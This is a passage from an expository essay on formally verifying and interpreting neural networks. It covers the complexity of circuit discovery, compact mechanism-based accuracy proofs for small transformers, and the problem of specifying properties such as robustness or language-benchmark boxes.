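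The same construction shows why it can be hard to decide what belongs in a circuit. Deleting the connection from z has the same effect as setting z to 0, so the deletion is harmless on all inputs exactly when φ has no solution. Testing one circuit on a fixed list of inputs is easy, but a network with 300 units has about 2·10⁹⁰ subsets of units that could be the circuit.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They proved that many versions of it, including some that allow approximate answers, are intractable for ordinary feedforward networks, but they also identified more modest questions that are tractable. The intractability results, like those for verification, describe the worst case, so a heuristic could still find a good circuit in a particular network. But they are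 a reason to doubt that any general method will always find the smallest circuit quickly.

### Proofs that use a known mechanism

Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to use that knowledge to avoid most of the search. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this with small transformers whose task was to output the largest of K numbers. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

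Knowing how a network works can shorten the proof that its answers are correct. In an idealised example, a network must output the largest of four numbers, each from 1 to 64. Checking every possible list takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose, however, that the network gives each number a fixed score and outputs the number in the list with the highest score. If the score for 2 exceeds the score for 1, the score for 3 exceeds the score for 2, and so on up to 64, the network must always choose the largest number. These 63 comparisons prove that all 16.8 million answers are correct.

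*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and derives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high bound after little computation. The program must confirm each step from the weights, so researchers don't have to trust the explanation. If the scores in the example did not rise as expected, the comparisons would reveal the error.

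Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism shortens proofs. They also found that one could grade how faithful an explanation is by the tightness of the bounds. Wu and colleagues later applied the same method to their group-multiplication networks.

The main obstacle is that real networks contain many small deviations from the idealised mechanism. Suppose ten deviations can each shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they are independent, their total effect is typically around 0.3 or less. A proof about every input has to allow for a total of 1, unless it can show that the deviations don't all point the same way. If the correct answer leads by only 0.5, the proof fails even though the network may never make a mistake. Gross and colleagues call these deviations structureless errors and suggest replacing some worst-case guarantees with estimates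 for typical cases. This might make the method usable on larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof in Hoare's sense.

Their networks were also very simple, with a single attention-only layer. They could not significantly shorten one part of the proof, and the work produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks. The method is more convincing for testing explanations than for finding them.

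### When nobody can state the property

All these proofs need a property to prove. Gopinath and colleagues point out that networks often learn from examples, without the kind of high-level specification that engineers write for other safety-critical software. A solver can check whether the output exceeds 1, but nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pixel grids that show a cat. Defining a good answer to an open question is even harder.

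Without a formal definition of a cat, researchers most often prove local robustness. They take an image that a person has labelled as a cat and check that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from it by at most a fixed amount per pixel, such as 2/255. The person's label takes the place of the definition. The proof covers only images within that limit. Moving the cat sideways by one pixel can change some colour values by far more than 2/255, so the shifted image usually falls outside the proof. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a network that answers "cat" for every image is perfectly robust.

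Other replies specify only part of what the network should do. The ACAS Xu properties describe the right advice in certain situations. A network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component should predict a shorter life when signs of wear increase. If a network plans the output of power stations, engineers can check whether its plan stays within the limits of the generators and lines. Such properties work well when the network approximates a calculation that engineers already understand, but a network can satisfy all of them and still give poor answers in other situations.

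Changes to an image such as a "shift" or "slant" are hard to define by a formula, so some researchers use another network to define them. In one competition benchmark, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tool checks that a classifier recognises all of them. The proof then depends on whether the generator, which also learned from examples, produces the right images.

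This dependence is especially clear with language. One task in the safeNLP benchmark is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers took such a question, generated many variants with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists and asked the tool to prove that a small classifier accepts every point in the box. The proof is feasible because the classifier has only 128 hidden units. But a new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may correspond to questions with another meaning or to no sentence at all. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

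Gopinath and colleagues also suggest inferring properties from the network and using them as its specification. But these properties describe what the network does, which may not be what it should do. In one of their examples, a network for handwritten digits mistook a 1 for a 2. They extracted an activation pattern from this image and found a region of similar images that the network also misclassified as 2s. A person still has to look at the images in that region and recognise them as 1s.
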